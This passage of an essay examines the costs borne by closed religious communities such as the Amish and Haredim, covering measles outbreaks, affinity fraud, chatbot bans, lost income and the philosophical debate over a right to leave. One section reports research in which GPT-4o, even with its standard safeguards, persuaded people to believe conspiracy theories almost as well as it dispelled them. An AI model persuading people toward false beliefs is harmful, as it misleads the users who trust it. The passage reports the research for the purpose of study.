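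The parents told a reporter that they had no strong feelings about vaccination. An Old Order Mennonite who had spent two decades as an administrator at a medical centre for such communities said that most people there were not against vaccines: "it's just too much bother, and dad didn't get it." Habit and inconvenience are enough to explain the choice of the boy's family. Misinformation had also reached the county. Five years earlier Kennedy, who then led an anti-vaccine organisation, had told an estimated 1,500 Amish people at a farm fair that the cure for measles was chicken soup and vitamin A. But nothing connects that speech, or any other false claim, to either family's choice.

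By 21 October the outbreak had reached about 1,300 cases and five deaths, making it the largest and deadliest in the United States in more than 30 years (McPhillips, *One US measles outbreak is proving particularly deadly*, 2026). ABC News reported a sixth measles-associated death two weeks later (*Pennsylvania reports 6th measles-associated death amid outbreak*, 2026). In Wisconsin, a health officer linked all 92 confirmed cases in three counties to trips to Pennsylvania.

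### Fraud among people who trust each other

Monroe Beachy, an Amish man in Sugarcreek, Ohio, ran an investment business for about 25 years. In its *Complaint* (2011), the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that he had raised at least $33 million between 1986 and 2010 from more than 2,600 investors, the vast majority of them Amish. In 2010 a sign on the office door announced that the business was closed because of an investigation. Amish America's *The Amish Investment Fund Bankruptcy* reports that the fund owed over $33 million and had $16.4 million. The shortfall of nearly $17 million averages about $6,400 per investor.

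Security experts call this affinity fraud, because the swindler and the victims belong to the same group. Investors who have known a man all their lives may feel it would be insulting to ask for audited accounts. The Beachy case also shows how a group's wish to settle things privately can hinder the response to a fraud. According to MAP Ministry's *Ohio man to plead guilty to defrauding fellow Amish in 29 states* (2012), federal prosecutors said that his church had hoped to shield the case from publicity and outside involvement. Church doctrine also shaped his defence. Beachy at first planned to plead no contest on religious grounds, against his lawyer's advice, according to McCarty's *`Amish Bernie Madoff' won't fight fraud charges* (2011). In 2012 he gave notice that he would plead guilty.

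The losses did not end such schemes. In January 2020 the SEC (2020) charged Philip Riehl, a Pennsylvania accountant, with defrauding Amish and Mennonite investors. He had allegedly raised about $60 million over nearly a decade.

However, none of this proves that the Amish lose more to fraud than other people do. Bernard Madoff, after whom newspapers nicknamed Beachy, took far more from investors with full access to the financial press, and many of them also trusted him because they moved in the same circles. Closure mostly lowers the chance that an outsider will ask an awkward question, and in Sugarcreek it took 24 years for one to do so.

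### Corrections that never arrive

A group sometimes needs an outsider to question its beliefs, and a chatbot can do that. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months, whereas the political persuasion in the British experiments had faded considerably after one month. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

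The same persuasive ability can also increase belief in conspiracies. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. A version of the model without its safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly the same. People also rated the AI more highly when it argued for the conspiracy.

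A community that bans chatbots avoids being deceived by them but also loses their corrections. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on which of the two its members would have encountered more often, and on which subjects. It might well be worthwhile for a group whose beliefs are mostly sound and whose enemies are active, but no group knows in advance which of its beliefs are unsound.

Costello and colleagues also found a reason to prefer a narrower rule. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but refuting them did not depend on falsehoods to the same extent. A community with its own chatbot could give it that instruction. This would help most with questions of fact, since an accurate AI can still be one-sided.

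An accurate chatbot might have helped the parents in Jerusalem decide when to take a sick child to hospital. But a chatbot could also have wrongly reassured them, and nobody has tested one with families like theirs. It would have been less help to a mother who already meant to vaccinate her children but couldn't get to the clinic.

### Work and income

The furniture maker whom Ems met started using his fax service because his customers had gradually moved all their ordering online, which put his business at risk. The service made his office slower. The Haredim who removed filters that interfered with their jobs evidently found the disruption too great.

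In Israel, the burden of refusing AI at work would fall heavily on Haredi women. They are often the main earners, since few Haredi men earn wages because the community encourages them to continue their religious studies. If a rabbi forbids AI even for making a living, as Gur's did for any tool that allows free conversation, mothers will often be the ones who have to explain this to an employer. The vaccination studies also found mothers struggling to get several children to a clinic, so a rule that slowed their work or lowered their pay could affect their lives outside work too.

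Nobody has measured how much income a community gives up by refusing AI. The loss is probably small so far, but it will grow if customers and employers come to expect everyone to work as fast as people who use AI. An Amish adult who decides that a smaller business is better for his family gives up money for something he values more. It is less clear whether the trade is good for his daughter, who left school at 14 and had no part in the decision.

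The Israeli sociologist Shlomo Fischer told Religion News Service that Haredim with better digital skills could get better jobs and would then depend less on the community. Spiriton suggests that AI could teach Haredim some of the language and mathematics that their schools leave out. This would greatly help a young person who wants to leave, and a leader might oppose it for that reason.

### Whether a right to leave is enough

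Many people would accept these drawbacks as long as members were free to leave. Political philosophers have argued about this for decades, often using the Amish as an example.

Wisconsin fined three Amish fathers $5 each for keeping their children, aged 14 and 15, out of high school. State law required schooling until 16. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It held that one or two more years of school would do little for the children, whom the Amish trained to support themselves, but could seriously damage the religion. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had considered only the parents' wishes. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that only one of the children had testified about her own views.

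The philosopher Chandran Kukathas defends leaving closed communities alone in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He argues that a community has authority over people because they go along with it, and that it loses this authority when they leave. He concludes that the state should protect their freedom to leave and make sure there is a wider society they can join, but should not reform the community. He admits that people can lose a great deal by leaving, but he thinks this does not make them unfree.

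Susan Moller Okin argued in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less education than boys, marry earlier and grow up less confident that they could manage alone. A right to leave does little for someone who has never had the means to imagine using it. A woman may also want to stay with the family and religion she loves but be treated more fairly within them, which a right to leave doesn't give her.

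Malki's story supports Okin on most points. She was legally free to leave at 18, but she couldn't picture anywhere to go, and the hurried search for a husband would soon have made leaving much harder. The Amish make leaving easier in one respect, because a teenager who leaves before baptism has broken no promise to the church. Most people who grow up Amish still stay. Anabaptist World reported an Elizabethtown College count showing that the Amish population grew by more than 10,000 in the year to 2026, and a group that wins few converts can't grow like that if most of its children leave. Kukathas could reasonably take this as a sign of contentment, though Okin could ask how many of those who stay had the schooling to do anything else.

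Kukathas answers her well by asking who would decide. If the state may step in whenever it judges that members couldn't realistically leave, officials have to decide how much education and what kind of upbringing make a person free. These officials would usually find the group's way of life unattractive already, and governments have used such powers to take children from minorities they wanted to dissolve. He would rather tolerate some bad communities than create an authority strong enough to correct them all.

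Okin's best answer is that his argument rests on people going along with the group, and children have not yet had a chance to agree or refuse. The Court in *Yoder* could respect the fathers' choice only by letting it determine what their children could choose later. This seems right to me about schooling, though it supports fairly modest changes, such as a few more years of general education, rather than the remaking of Amish life.

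Chatbots change the dispute a little because they make it easier to learn about life outside, and that knowledge was one of the things Malki lacked. They don't prevent the loss of parents and friends. A community that blocks chatbots makes leaving harder. When it asks adults to give up chatbots, Kukathas can say that those adults have accepted the rule by staying. That defence is much weaker when the community also blocks the telephone numbers of groups that help people leave, because it then interferes with the freedom to leave, the one freedom his argument depends on.

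A right to leave also doesn't protect people who were never members. Measles spread from Pennsylvania to Wisconsin, and New York's taxpayers paid for the city's response. Courts have been less willing to defer to parents on vaccination than in *Yoder*. In June 2026, Amish parents and schools in New York lost a second bid for a religious exemption from the state's vaccine requirements.

### Which costs a community could avoid

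New York's Orthodox communities became much safer from measles without becoming less Orthodox. During the outbreak, the share of Williamsburg's children aged one to four with at least one dose of vaccine rose from 79.5% to 91.1%. Health officials worked with religious leaders and local doctors, but they also used their legal powers. Israel's COVID-19 campaign relied almost entirely on encouragement. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy and access barriers to achieve persistent progress* describes how it reached the ultra-Orthodox through their own magazines, recorded telephone messages and posters, often with a suitable verse from the Bible. Uptake was slower than in the general population, but there was no substantial resistance. Low vaccination is not limited to closed groups, and Kasstan notes that researchers have mostly studied refusal among educated, middle-class white parents.

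Fraud would also be easier to prevent than the Beachy case suggests. A church could expect anyone who manages other members' savings to have an outside accountant check the books every year. This would give one outsider access to some financial records without threatening anyone's beliefs.

The blocked helplines are another avoidable loss. Esty Shushan, who founded a Haredi feminist organisation, wants emergency numbers unblocked but argues against widespread smartphone use, and finds something beautiful in her community's wish for a simpler life. Her position shows that a member can object to one part of the system without wanting to open the rest. A community could likewise adopt AI selectively and keep many of its benefits.

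Other harms are harder to remove because the community's protection depends on them. Members who learn to distrust outsiders in general will also distrust the ones who are right. Schooling is a mixed case. A church could add two years of science and mathematics without changing its doctrine, but its young people would then find it easier to earn a living elsewhere, and some would leave. Shunning is the clearest example. A family could keep welcoming a son who had left, and many parents would surely like to, but the other children stay partly because they know they would be shut out if they left.
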